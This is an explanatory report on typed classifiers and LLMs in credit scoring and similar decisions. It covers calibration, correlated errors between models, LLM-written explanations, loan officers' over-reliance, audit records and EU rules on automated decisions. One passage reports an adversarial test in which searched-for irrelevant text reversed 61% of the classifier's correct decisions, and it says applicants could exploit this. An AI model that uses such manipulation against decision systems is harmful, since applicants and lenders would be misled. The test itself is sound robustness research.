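The typed format does not seem to make a model more accurate. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed 28 papers from the first days after Jev's release. Only five compared a typed classifier with an ordinary LLM's answer probabilities, and those five found no clear advantage for the typed classifier. In the closest comparison, both were 76.1% accurate.

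### How many past cases a lender needs

*JevRisk* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) tested Jev on real loans from Home Credit and LendingClub. Ordinary code first computed warning signs that European bank regulators list, such as a payment five or more days late. Jev then received these with the applicant's details and answered one question about the applicant's risk and one about their occupation, each with a probability. The system multiplied the two probabilities to get a score. Jev had no training on either lender's outcomes.

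The table gives the ROC-AUC for each method, so 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

| Method | Past loans used for training | Home Credit | LendingClub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the warning signs | None | 0.587 | 0.574 |
| Jev | None | 0.628 | 0.651 |
| Logistic regression | 300 | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.629 |
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 0.673 | 0.653 |
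| Ensemble of trees | 1,000 | 0.610 | 0.591 |
| Ensemble of trees | 3,000 | 0.630 | 0.609 |

Jev performed about as well as a regression trained on 1,000 loans at Home Credit and one trained on 3,000 at LendingClub. That would help a new lender, or an established one with a new product, since it can take months or years to find out who repays. A bank with tens of thousands of past loans would probably do better with its own model. All the methods in the table rank borrowers rather poorly.

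The same study tested Jev on spotting customers at high risk of money laundering. Jev scored 0.923 without training, compared with 0.957 for an ensemble of trees trained on 38,712 customers. Those customers were synthetic, and the target was a bank's own risk rating, so the test does not show whether Jev can find actual money launderers.

Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller advantage. They tested four typed classifiers and three LLMs on rows from ten public datasets, without giving them any examples. On a scale from 0 to 100 that gives each possible outcome equal weight, the typed classifiers scored between 52 and 61 and the LLMs between 44 and 63. The best of them, GPT-6 Luna, was well behind LightGBM, which scored 80 after training on all the available rows. Trained models needed as few as 64 labelled rows to catch up.

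Defaults are rare, which may partly explain the difference between 64 rows and 1,000 loans. Only 8% of Home Credit's applicants had payment difficulties, so 1,000 loans include about 80 bad ones. The warning signs also helped Jev from the start, because experts had already worked out which facts mattered.

### Free text

Like LLMs, typed classifiers can read a letter directly. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets without giving it any examples, and it answered 97% of English reading questions correctly. Its median accuracy across 122 languages and dialects was 91%, but its accuracy in Nigerian Fulfulde was 37%. A bank that used Jev to read letters would therefore serve some customers much worse than others. Jev was also weak at deciding whether clauses in German consumer contracts were legally void. It ranked a void clause above a valid one only 78% of the time.

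The strongest LLMs are more accurate than Jev on reading tasks. Tang and Zheng cite a study of road crash reports in which Jev scored 0.91 on F1 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.97. F1 combines the share of relevant items a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Jev answered 77% of questions about contracts correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83%.

Most of these tests measure whether a model understands a text. There is much less evidence that reading more text improves predictions about people. In the LendingClub test, asking Jev separately about each applicant's occupation, which applicants had described in their own words, raised the ROC-AUC only from 0.644 to 0.651. The most relevant positive result is from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), which reports that fine-tuning an LLM on summaries of caseworkers' notes could improve both accuracy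 and fairness in housing placements.

### Predicting the right outcome

An LLM can also write the code for a statistical model instead of making predictions itself. That model may be easy to read and accurate on past data, yet predict the wrong thing. Zhang and Coston tested whether LLMs avoid this mistake when past decisions changed the outcomes in the data.

Suppose a child welfare office wants to know which children would be at risk if it did nothing. Among 100 past cases with the same recorded facts, it helped 80 families, and 8 of them were reported again. It did nothing for the other 20, and 10 of those were reported again. A model trained on all the cases predicts a risk of 18%, because 18 of the 100 families were reported again, but the risk without help is 50%. With Y for the outcome, X for the recorded facts and T = 0 for no help, the office needs the average of Y given X and T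 = 0, but the model has learned the average of Y given X. One remedy is to train only on families who received no help. This works if, among families with the same recorded facts, the choice of whom to help did not depend on their risk.

Eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote such code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. When the prompt gave no hint of the problem, the six older models handled it correctly in none of the child welfare or healthcare cases and in 20% of the employment cases. The five newer models did so in 23% of child welfare cases, 2% of healthcare cases and 78% of employment cases. When the prompt briefly described how past decisions affected outcomes, the newer models got it right almost every time. With full instructions, the success rate was 99% to 100%.

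The models often mentioned the problem without fixing it. In child welfare, the newer models did this in 57% of their responses when given no hint. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote that its predictions described risk under past screening practices, which was true of its code but not what the office needed. A manager could easily miss such a remark. Zhang and Coston also cite an experiment in which expert analysts followed their AI assistant's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of their choices about how to set up an analysis.

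### Are the probabilities right?

As in the earlier recession example, a model that overstates the chance of repayment can lead a lender to approve loans that lose money. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), TypeSafe's founder, Almeida, writes that Jev's probabilities are calibrated and that ordinary LLMs tend to be overconfident. Deußer and colleagues compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary LLM with downloadable weights, using the probabilities Qwen assigned to the permitted answers. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points.

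| Type of question | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| A choice from several options | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| A single yes/no question | 5.2 | 11.3 |
| Many yes/no questions about one text | 16.8 | 11.9 |

The figures for choices depend heavily on three large datasets. When every dataset counts equally, the two models are nearly equal, at 7.4 points for Jev and 7.5 for Qwen. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reported that the raw probabilities of its own open model were better calibrated than Jev's.

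Jev did worst when it had to check a text for many things that are individually rare. On average, it estimated a 21% chance that each was present, but only 4% were. The LLMs that predicted reoffending too often had a similar problem, because they also had no information about how common the outcome was. A lender that uses Jev to check each file for 20 kinds of fraud could expect many false alarms at a threshold of 0.5. Setting a separate threshold for each question, using 1,000 labelled examples, raised Jev's F1 score for finding unfair contract clauses from 0.50 to 0.75.

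In other tests, calibration also depended on the task and on how the user asked the question. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) used questions whose true probabilities were known. Jev's answers were close to those probabilities for yes/no questions and scores, but when the same questions were put as a choice between options, it tended to give very high probabilities to any option whose true probability was at least 50%. *More Features Are Not More Evidence* (2026) asked Jev to recognise people's activities from sensor readings. On three datasets, Jev gave its top answer an average probability of 37%, 58% and 30%, but that answer was right only 11%, 24% and 17% of the time, respectively.

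Almeida also writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". Jev always returns one of the permitted answers, so it cannot return a policy or a payment that the user did not list. It can still give a high probability to the wrong answer.

A lender can correct poor calibration by comparing the model's probabilities with what happened in past cases. In the crash report study, this cut Jev's calibration error to less than a third of its original value. The correction needs labelled cases, however, so it would be difficult for a lender that chose Jev because it had few of them. The JevRisk score is the product of two probabilities, and the researchers intend it only for ranking. A lender that wanted an applicant's probability of repaying would first have to fit one using its own loans.

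### Cheaper judges that make the same mistakes

When a typed classifier has low confidence in its answer, a system can pass the case to a larger LLM. Passing on just these cases saves money, but it improves accuracy only if the LLM gets right what the classifier gets wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on a task that resembles checking an application against a policy. The models judged whether, or how well, a piece of writing met each criterion in a list. The study compared 5,003 judgments with those of human raters across nine sets of material, or panels, including chemistry answers, health advice from chatbots, and essays by people learning English.

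Jev and Perplexity's Decider were each compared with three fast, inexpensive LLMs (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on every panel, which made 27 comparisons. Jev was significantly better in four and worse in four. The Decider was significantly better in eight and worse in five. Many of the remaining comparisons were too imprecise to show that the classifier and the LLM were equally good.

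All 5,003 judgments cost about six cents with Jev. The LLMs cost 29, 66 and 325 times as much, and took 30 to 220 times as long. These ratios depend on how much the LLM writes. The LLMs in this study reasoned before each judgment and then explained it, and this output made up 60% of Gemini's bill. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Luna wrote only short answers and cost between 1.6 and 8 times as much as Jev.

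On the two panels with only yes/no criteria, Jev's calibration error was between 5.6 and 9.6 percentage points. On six of the seven panels that used a scale, its confidence gave some indication of which answers were right, but on the essays it gave none. Jev matched the human rating for 13% of the essay judgments, while the Decider matched it for 47%.

Jev and the three LLMs made many of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 mistakes that Jev was most confident about on each panel with a scale, 84 in all, and found that the three LLMs had given the same wrong answer in 96% of cases. If the models had made their errors independently, the figure would have been about 50%. More expensive LLMs from the same companies repeated 95% of these mistakes. For the Decider's most confident mistakes, the figure was 87%, compared with an expected 48%. The human raters had disagreed about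 many of these items, so some of the "mistakes" may be matters of opinion, but the overlap also appeared where the raters were unanimous.

Sending uncertain cases to one of the inexpensive LLMs therefore improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model, even when the researchers chose the threshold with hindsight. A lender that uses an LLM to check a typed classifier's decisions should not treat agreement between the two as strong evidence that a decision is correct. The same applies to TypeSafe's own tests, which, according to Tang and Zheng, compared Jev with the average answer of two leading LLMs.

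### Repeating and explaining a typed decision

Typed classifiers can give different answers to the same input. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran the chemistry panel through Jev five times, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. Every change was on an item whose average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, so a lender could avoid most of these reversals by sending cases in that range to an employee. The Decider gave identical probabilities when they repeated some of the requests minutes later, although Perplexity warns of occasional differences.

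OpenAI's typed classifier, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, always gave the same decision when Zhang and colleagues repeated a request, but reversing the order of the options changed 23% of its decisions about table rows. Jev, Clef and Kev-27B changed only 2% to 8% of their decisions when the options were renamed or reordered. All four were sensitive to the layout of the data, and 32% to 40% of their decisions changed under at least one harmless rewrite, such as listing the columns in a different order. Overall accuracy hardly changed, much as Priest found when rewording complaints. The probabilities help to identify fragile decisions. Among the quarter of rows about which each typed classifier was most confident, no more than about 3% of decisions changed.

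Tang and Zheng describe a test in which an attacker added irrelevant text, searching for the wording most effective at changing Jev's decisions. This reversed 61% of the decisions Jev had originally got right, while neutral additions reversed 2%. Applicants who can submit their own documents might be able to exploit this.

Because a typed classifier writes no text, it gives no reasons. This avoids persuasive but false explanations, though a refused applicant receives only a number. The code around the classifier is readable, so in the JevRisk system an auditor can check every warning sign and where its threshold came from. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Jev's own judgment remains unexplained.

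The low price does make one kind of explanation practical. Scoring all 307,511 Home Credit applicants cost about $15. At that rate, it would cost about 25 cents to do the 5,000 or so runs described earlier, which find any one or two changes that would reverse a refusal on a form of 100 facts. The lender should confirm each reversal with several runs, because a change that only just moves the score across the threshold in one run might not do so in another.

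## Language models used around a statistical model

A lender can keep its scorecard and use an LLM to propose the card's questions, answer them from documents, explain the result, or advise the official who makes the final decision. None of these uses changes the card's arithmetic, but the LLM can affect who gets a loan and what applicants learn about the decision.

### Reading documents into answers

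When an LLM extracts the five answers from documents, a program can still find the minimum change and the smallest sufficient reason exactly, but both depend on the answers the LLM returned. If a refusal letter cites a missed payment and the applicant replies that there was none, somebody has to check the bank statement, because the card can't show whether the payment was missed.

A single reading error can change the decision for an applicant near the threshold. Suppose the LLM misreads each answer 2% of the time, independently of the others. For the applicant with 5 points, misreading any one of the payment record, the savings or the home is enough for an approval. The chance of a wrong approval is 5.7%, slightly below 3 × 2% = 6% because errors can coincide or cancel out. An applicant with all 11 points would still get the loan after any single misreading. A wrong refusal would require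 misreading the payment record together with the job or the debts, or making at least three errors, and its probability is less than 0.1%.

The minimum change therefore shows which applicants are most exposed to reading errors. Each answer that could reverse a decision on its own adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of a wrong outcome, while each pair of answers that could reverse it only together adds about 0.04 percentage points. An applicant with only a clean payment record and modest debts scores exactly 6, and the lender would wrongly refuse them 3.9% of the time.

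An LLM can be accurate on average but much less accurate for some applicants. In the invented population, 80% of applicants have a clean payment record. An LLM that never reports a missed payment that didn't happen, but overlooks 10% of real ones, is right about whether an applicant has missed a payment in 98% of files. For this applicant, who has missed a payment, the 10% error rate raises the chance of a wrong approval to 13%.

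Errors are also unlikely to be independent. An LLM that misreads one bank's statement layout may do so for every customer of that bank. Different LLMs often make the same mistakes, as the earlier comparison of typed classifiers and LLMs showed, so a majority vote of three readers probably wouldn't cut the error rate from 2% to about 0.1%, as it would if their errors were independent. Complaints will reveal some errors, such as a letter that cites a payment the applicant didn't miss, but an applicant who gets a loan by mistake has no reason to object.

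Unlike a missed payment, which somebody can look up, some features that LLMs produce are matters of judgement. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), an LLM rated texts on qualities such as how specific the main noun in a title was. For projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, that rating had by far the largest influence on the statistical model, with an average absolute SHAP value of 2.25, compared with 0.24 for the next feature, also from the LLM, and 0.09 for the project's funding goal in dollars. The paper argues that because these features have readable names, SHAP can give each decision a transparent audit trail. But SHAP shows only how much the specificity rating influenced the statistical model's output, not how the LLM arrived at the rating or whether another run would give the same one.

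Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, offer a way to measure how reliable such ratings are. An LLM compares texts two at a time and notes which features distinguish them and which text is stronger on each. A statistical model then treats these notes as noisy data. Let Δ be the true difference between two texts on some feature, and σ the function that turns the scorecard's log-odds into a probability. The model assumes:

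probability that the LLM mentions the feature = σ(f(Δ) + γ)

probability that it then favours the text shown first = σ(Δ + β)

Here f grows with the size of the difference, γ is the LLM's general tendency to mention the feature, and β is its tendency to favor whichever text comes first. Estimating all of these together keeps the LLM's two tendencies out of the scores. The method also drops any feature whose scores vary mainly because of estimation error.

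On 200 synthetic cover letters, the method recovered every planted feature, whereas LLMs that read the whole set or a sample at once missed some and merged others. The drawback for a lender is that scores come from comparisons with other people's texts, so the lender must score a new applicant by either running more comparisons or asking the LLM for a direct rating, which is cheaper but lacks the correction for order.

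### Writing the rules in advance

An LLM can help build a scorecard that then works without the LLM and is as repeatable and tractable as any other scorecard. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that builds medical checklists this way, with one point for each rule.

GPT-5 proposes yes/no rules in a restricted format, such as whether a measurement is above a limit or has fallen over time. It receives summary statistics but no individual patient's records. Ordinary code then tests each rule on patient data and discards those that barely distinguish patients who had the outcome from those who didn't, as well as those that flag nearly the same patients as a rule it has already kept. An LLM step then removes rules that make no clinical sense, and another proposes short checklists from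 the rest. Code measures how well each checklist predicts the outcome, keeps the best one and sets its threshold.

The researchers tested AgentScore on eight tasks using hospital records, such as predicting how long patients would stay. They compared it with three programs that search for short scores without an LLM (Optimal Checklists, RiskSLIM and FasterRisk) and with ordinary statistical models.

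| Method | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| LLM alone, without tests on data | 0.59 |
| Optimal Checklists | 0.62 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.66 |
| FasterRisk | 0.68 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| Decision tree | 0.73 |

Testing the LLM's rules on patient data made the largest difference, since the rules scored only 0.59 without it. AgentScore did slightly worse than a regression or a tree, but its checklists are easier to use at a bedside. Eighteen clinicians compared four of these checklists with scores from FasterRisk, assuming both predicted equally well. They preferred AgentScore's checklists for use in practice in 81% of judgements.

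One checklist estimates the risk of death for people with cystic fibrosis, a genetic disease that damages the lungs. It gives one point for each of the following:

- lung function at least 15% below the patient's best in the past five years
- lung function at or below 50% of the expected value
- lung function at or below 30% of the expected value
- at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home

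Two points mean high risk. Anyone at or below 30% is also below 50%, so this measurement alone is a sufficient reason for a high-risk result. A doctor can work this out from the list without software.

An LLM can also write the rules as program code. Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, had GPT-5.2 write rules to predict start-up founders' success from facts such as whether they had already sold a company. A program ran the rules on the profiles of 4,500 founders, 9% of whom were successful, and kept the rules that picked out successes significantly more often than chance. A logistic regression then combined the remaining rules. The LLM is not used after it has written the code, so the same profile always gets the same result.

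The predictions were less impressive than the paper's summary suggests. After the first round of rule-writing, 30.6% of the founders the system selected were successful. This rose to 37.5% after a second round, compared with 30.0% when GPT-4o judged the founders directly. But the system's F0.5 score, which also accounts for the successes it missed, fell from 27.7% to 25.0%, just below GPT-4o's 25.7%. The second-round figures are also inconsistent, because the reported precision and recall would normally give an F0.5 of about 30%.

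Mahesh and colleagues also chose the rules using all 4,500 founders, including those they later used to test the regression, so the results are probably too optimistic. The second-round rule with the highest success rate, about experience in cybersecurity, matched only about 17 founders, well below the study's own minimum of 45 (1% of founders). About ten of those 17 had succeeded.

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns an LLM's judgement into a regression. The LLM lists yes/no factors that matter for a decision, then rates up to 256 combinations of them on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A program fits a regression to these ratings, including weights for pairs of factors, and jointly estimates the probability each phrase stands for.

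Unlike the other two systems, IDEA needs the LLM for every decision. The LLM reads each case and marks each factor as yes, no or undetermined. It then fills in the undetermined factors 50 times, and the program averages the resulting probabilities. This brings back the risk that the LLM will misread a case. When people checked 150 cases, Qwen-3-32B was right 91.5% of the time about whether the text settled a factor.

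Across five datasets, Qwen-3-32B's average accuracy was 78.6% with IDEA and 73.2% with the best of the other methods. GPT-5.2 achieved 77.9%. On the German Credit dataset, IDEA's accuracy was only 68.9%. In the original version of that data, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so approving everyone would be right 70% of the time. IDEA may have done poorly there because its weights come from the LLM's beliefs about lending rather than from repayment records.

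IDEA's main advantage is that experts can edit it. Setting a factor's weights to zero removes it from the regression completely, while telling LLMs in words to ignore a factor reduced its influence by only 6% to 43%. In a user study, experts' edits to the weights corrected 38% of IDEA's errors, compared with 12% when experts gave similar feedback in words to an ordinary LLM. But a deleted factor might still affect the result indirectly. For example, if housing is deleted as a factor but the file mentions that an applicant rents, the LLM could use this to estimate whether they have savings.

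### Can anyone explain how the rules came about?

The developers of an AgentScore checklist can record every proposed rule and its test results, so an auditor can see why the code rejected one rule and kept another. It is much harder to establish why the LLM proposed those rules and not others. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that AgentScore can miss useful patterns if the LLM doesn't propose them, and may not find the best possible checklist.

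The LLM also influences which of the surviving rules are combined in a checklist. Ordinary optimisation software could do this reproducibly, but the researchers used an LLM because the software tended to pick several rules that measured the same thing. Since equally accurate checklists can disagree about a patient, the LLM's influence could determine that patient's result. Any explanation it gave for favouring one checklist would be no more trustworthy than its explanations for other decisions.

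This is a smaller problem than an unexplained decision about a person. Committees of doctors also choose the questions for medical scores, and nobody can fully reconstruct their thinking. A hospital can still judge each rule by its wording and its results. But a rule can predict well and still be unacceptable, for instance if a postcode stands in for ethnicity. AgentScore has no built-in check for fairness between groups, so the people who adopt a checklist need to be able to defend every rule themselves. They should also find out whose results would change under the next-best checklist.

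### Putting a score into words

An LLM that only explains a score can't change the decision, and the lender can compare its explanation with the figures behind the score. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs preserve such figures. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on LendingClub loans, using 24 facts about each loan. For each of 500 loans, they ranked the facts by their influence on the prediction.

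GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to return these rankings exactly as given. They made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, when Claude changed the number of late payments in the past two years to the number in the past two months. This is an excellent record, although this mistake would matter in a letter. But the LLMs only had to copy a list. They wrote no prose and did not have to state whether a fact had helped or harmed the borrower.

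The LLMs did much worse when they had to work out the most important facts from the borrower's details and the predicted risk. On average, their top four matched 6% to 23% of the reference list, or 18% to 52% after two worked examples. Choosing four of the 24 facts at random would match 17%.

The reference list may explain part of the mismatch for the regression, because the researchers ranked each fact by its weight times the borrower's value. This can give odd results unless the values are measured from their averages. For example, the invented applicant's missed payment would count for 4 × 0 = 0 points and rank last, although its Shapley value of −3.2 is the largest of the five in magnitude. Clearly, a lender should still give the LLM the attributions rather than ask it to guess them.

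An LLM that writes full explanations can make mistakes even when it is given the attributions. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five LLMs the three largest SHAP values for people whom a model had turned down for credit, promotion or law school, or assigned to remedial classes. The LLMs also received each person's details and the typical values for people with a favourable result. Particular values in a person's file sometimes led the LLMs to make plausible but false statements. Those values were more common in some social groups than in others, so some groups received less accurate explanations.

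The researchers also varied whether they told the LLM a person's sex, age or other protected characteristic, and sometimes replaced that characteristic with a different one. When the LLMs had this information, they gave some historically disadvantaged groups less explanation or described them more negatively. Withholding this information removed most of these differences, but not the false statements. A more faithful LLM removed the differences in accuracy.

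*NEURON* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its LLM explanations of a clinical model mentioned facts that accounted for 94% of the total SHAP values, though this figure doesn't measure whether they described the effects of those facts correctly. The explanations also scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect what people want from an explanation, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP values alone.

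An LLM's explanation of a prediction can sound right and still omit some of the factors behind it. In a medical example from *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026), a random forest predicted that a patient had diabetes. LIME gave a weight of 0.319 to the patient's glucose level, 0.114 to body mass index and 0.067 to age, but the LLM's explanation based the diagnosis on glucose alone. The paper describes the LLM's explanation as consistent with LIME's, and they do agree on the most important factor, but a doctor who read only the LLM's text would not learn that body mass index and age had also counted.

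In this example, the LLM made its own diagnosis without seeing the forest's prediction or the LIME weights. The system displays the LLM's explanation whenever the two diagnoses match, which happened in 82% of cases. The doctor therefore reads the LLM's argument for its own diagnosis, placed beside the forest's diagnosis. In a separate mode, the LLM receives the forest's prediction and the weights, which makes that mode better suited to explaining the forest.

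An explanation can also match the attributions and still mislead. If an LLM accurately wrote that the invented applicant's lack of savings had little effect on the score, the applicant might conclude that saving more would be pointless, even though a month's savings would reverse the refusal. To avoid this, the lender should give the LLM the minimum changes as well as the attributions. For a card with five questions, the lender could instead write one fixed sentence for each answer and not use an LLM.

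In the bank system that Quirini and colleagues propose, each document that the LLM retrieves has a version number, a review date and a named custodian, so an auditor can find the exact policy that an explanation cites. Somebody still has to confirm that the cited passage supports the conclusion. In the diabetes example, the LLM cited several medical documents but noted that none gave specific criteria for diagnosing diabetes.

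The proposal also includes regular fine-tuning on recent decisions to match the bank's tone and format. The same decision could then get a different explanation after each update. It also seems too strong to claim that the system can detect when a rule disadvantages a group while it checks individual cases. A single file can't show this, so the bank would have to compare outcomes across many applicants.

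### Advising an official

When an LLM advises a loan officer, the final decision depends on both the LLM and the officer. The officer can rely on the advice too much, by accepting wrong recommendations, or too little, by rejecting correct ones. The share of cases in which the officer agrees with the LLM doesn't measure either problem.

Suppose an LLM advises on 1,000 loans and is right about 850 of them.

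| Officer | Wrong advice rejected (of 150) | Correct advice rejected (of 850) | Agreement with the LLM | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 0 | 0 | 100% | 850 |
| Rejects only wrong advice | 60 | 0 | 94% | 910 |
| Rejects some of both | 60 | 85 | 85.5% | 825 |

The officer who disagrees with the LLM most often makes the fewest correct decisions, and the lender would do better to follow the LLM automatically than to rely on that officer. The officer who agrees with the LLM 94% of the time improves on its advice the most, although a supervisor who saw only that figure might suspect them of accepting whatever the LLM recommends.

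Experiments with people give little support for the assumption that explanations help officials tell good advice from bad. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations and did not improve the combined performance of person and AI. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw SHAP or LIME explanations were less accurate than people who saw only the data.

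More recent studies in the same review suggest why people may not notice the problem. Shymanski and colleagues (2025) found that users were as satisfied with explanations containing no real information as with ones they could act on. Fan and colleagues (2026) documented that fluent wording and framing in LLM explanations can keep people trusting wrong answers. Spillner and colleagues (2026) found that the trust people report differs from how much they rely on a system, so a survey of officers would be a poor test of over-reliance.

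Lukassen and colleagues also ran five experiments on written explanations, with LLMs in place of human readers. A statistical model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned its SHAP values into text. The same two LLMs then read the explanations and, in one task, estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges.

| Information added to the forecast and its inputs | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
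|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 3.33 |
| SHAP values | 38% | 3.41 |
| The model's past accuracy | 39% | 3.50 |
| SHAP values and past accuracy | 42% | 3.81 |
| Both, plus a written explanation | 39% | 3.92 |

No difference in accuracy was statistically significant. The information raised confidence, but adding the written explanation to the figures made little difference. The task may have been too hard to reveal any benefit, since always choosing the most common range would have been right 48% of the time.

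Written explanations did not improve accuracy in any of the five tasks, and a control experiment suggested that confidence rose because there was more text, regardless of its content. When the researchers gave the forecasting model abnormal inputs, readers with a written explanation seemed less likely to flag the forecast as unreliable. A loan officer might react differently from an LLM, so these results are a reason to test written explanations on officers, but they do not show how officers behave.

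Having officers record a provisional decision before they see the advice may reduce over-reliance on it, as the apartment-price experiments suggested. This takes longer, and it helps only if the officer reads the file properly the first time.

In *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions*, Sachan, Miller and Nguyen (2025) propose sending people only the cases the LLM is uncertain about. This saves time, but nobody reviews the LLM's confident mistakes. A lender using this approach should also send its officers a random sample of the cases the LLM is confident about.

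### Tests and records

When an LLM reads documents, each field it extracts needs a separate audit. Staff compare its answers with the original documents and count the errors in each direction. If they check 1,000 files and find 20 errors about whether the applicant missed a payment, the true error rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. But if all 20 errors are missed payments that the LLM overlooked, and only 200 of the applicants had missed a payment, the error rate for those 200 is 10%, with a plausible range of about 6% to 15%. For each error, the lender should also run both the LLM's answer and the correct one through the card, because only some errors change a decision.

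LLM-written rules need to be tested on cases that nobody used to propose, select or combine them. For loans, the best test cases are later borrowers, because they also show whether the rules still work when conditions change. After testing, the lender should keep the rules unchanged and treat any revision as a new model.

A program can do part of the checking of written explanations. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one LLM extracts each fact's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and reports mismatches for another LLM to correct. These checks would catch a late payment described as a strength, but not an invented cause, such as a claim that the applicant paid late because of poor budgeting. People should therefore also read a sample of the explanations.

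Geng and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which the LLM receives the borrower's details with a shuffled ranking. If it describes the usual credit factors instead of the ranking it was given, it is relying on patterns from its training. A lender can also change only the applicant's sex or age, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did, and check whether the explanation changes.

The lender can test officers by adding old cases with deliberately wrong advice to their queue, without letting the resulting decisions reach real applicants. Suppose it wants to know whether a new explanation reduces the share of wrong advice that officers accept from 40% to 30%. It would need about 360 cases with wrong advice in each group, one with the new explanation and one without, even ignoring differences between officers. If 10% of the LLM's normal advice is wrong, collecting that many from everyday work would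 take about 3,600 cases per group.

All four arrangements need fixed versions of the LLM, the prompt and the scorecard. Before switching to a new version, the lender can run it on files that staff have already checked and look at every changed answer, decision and explanation. Without this check, the lender could adopt an update that improves average accuracy but makes the readings worse for one bank's customers.

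The lender also needs records that let it replay a decision. Sachan and colleagues propose saving the prompt, the response, the model's name, the official's identity, the explanation and the final decision. The system stores a short digital fingerprint of each record on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. If somebody later changes the record, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored one. A match doesn't show that the record was complete or correct to begin with. Repeating the LLM's part would also require the model version, sampling settings and retrieved documents.

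The scorecard's part is much easier to replay, because the five saved answers are enough to reproduce the total. If the refused applicant complains, an investigator can compare those answers with the bank statements, add up the points and check the letter against the result. If an officer made the final decision, the investigator also needs the officer's provisional view and the advice the officer saw. The investigator can then tell whether the LLM misread a document, the letter gave the wrong reason, or the officer changed a decision after seeing the advice.

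## What law and bank supervision require of each kind of model

A refused applicant may have a legal right to an explanation, and the lender's supervisor may want evidence that the lender understands and controls its model. Both are easier to provide if a scorecard made the decision than if an LLM read the whole file and decided by itself.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can still automate the decision if, for instance, a contract makes it necessary or the applicant explicitly consents. It must then let the applicant ask for human intervention, put their case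 and contest the result. Under Article 15, the lender must also give applicants who ask "meaningful information about the logic involved".

For years, credit bureaus and lenders could both avoid this duty. The bureau could argue that it only calculated a score and the lender made the decision, while the lender didn't know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023, when it held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that an automated score is itself an Article 22 decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning would apply to a vendor whose LLM scores applicants for a lender that nearly always follows the score. Whether an applicant has rights under Article 22 may therefore depend on how often loan officers depart from the score.

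In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the information must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically rated the customer's credit standing. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used, and how. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

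Handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a full description of every step does not meet this standard, as Data Protection Hub summarises the ruling. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

With the scorecard, the lender can meet the standard exactly. It can tell the applicant that it used five answers, that the applicant lost 4 points for the missed payment and 1 each for having no savings and no home, and that the total of 5 was one point below the threshold. It can also say that changing any one of those three answers would have led to approval.

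With the LLM, the lender can list the personal data it put in the prompt, but it can't establish exactly which data affected the refusal or how. The LLM's stated reasons may omit something that influenced the refusal, and attribution methods give only estimates. The word "actually" in the judgment matters because a sensible account of how lenders usually treat missed payments doesn't describe what produced this refusal.

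The Court's suggestion about different data is much easier to follow. The lender can replace the missed payment with a clean record, rerun the file and report the result. If the LLM's decisions vary between runs, the lender can report how often the application was approved, such as in 70 of 100 runs. But the Court did not say that such tests could replace a description of the procedure, so it is unclear whether they would be enough on their own.

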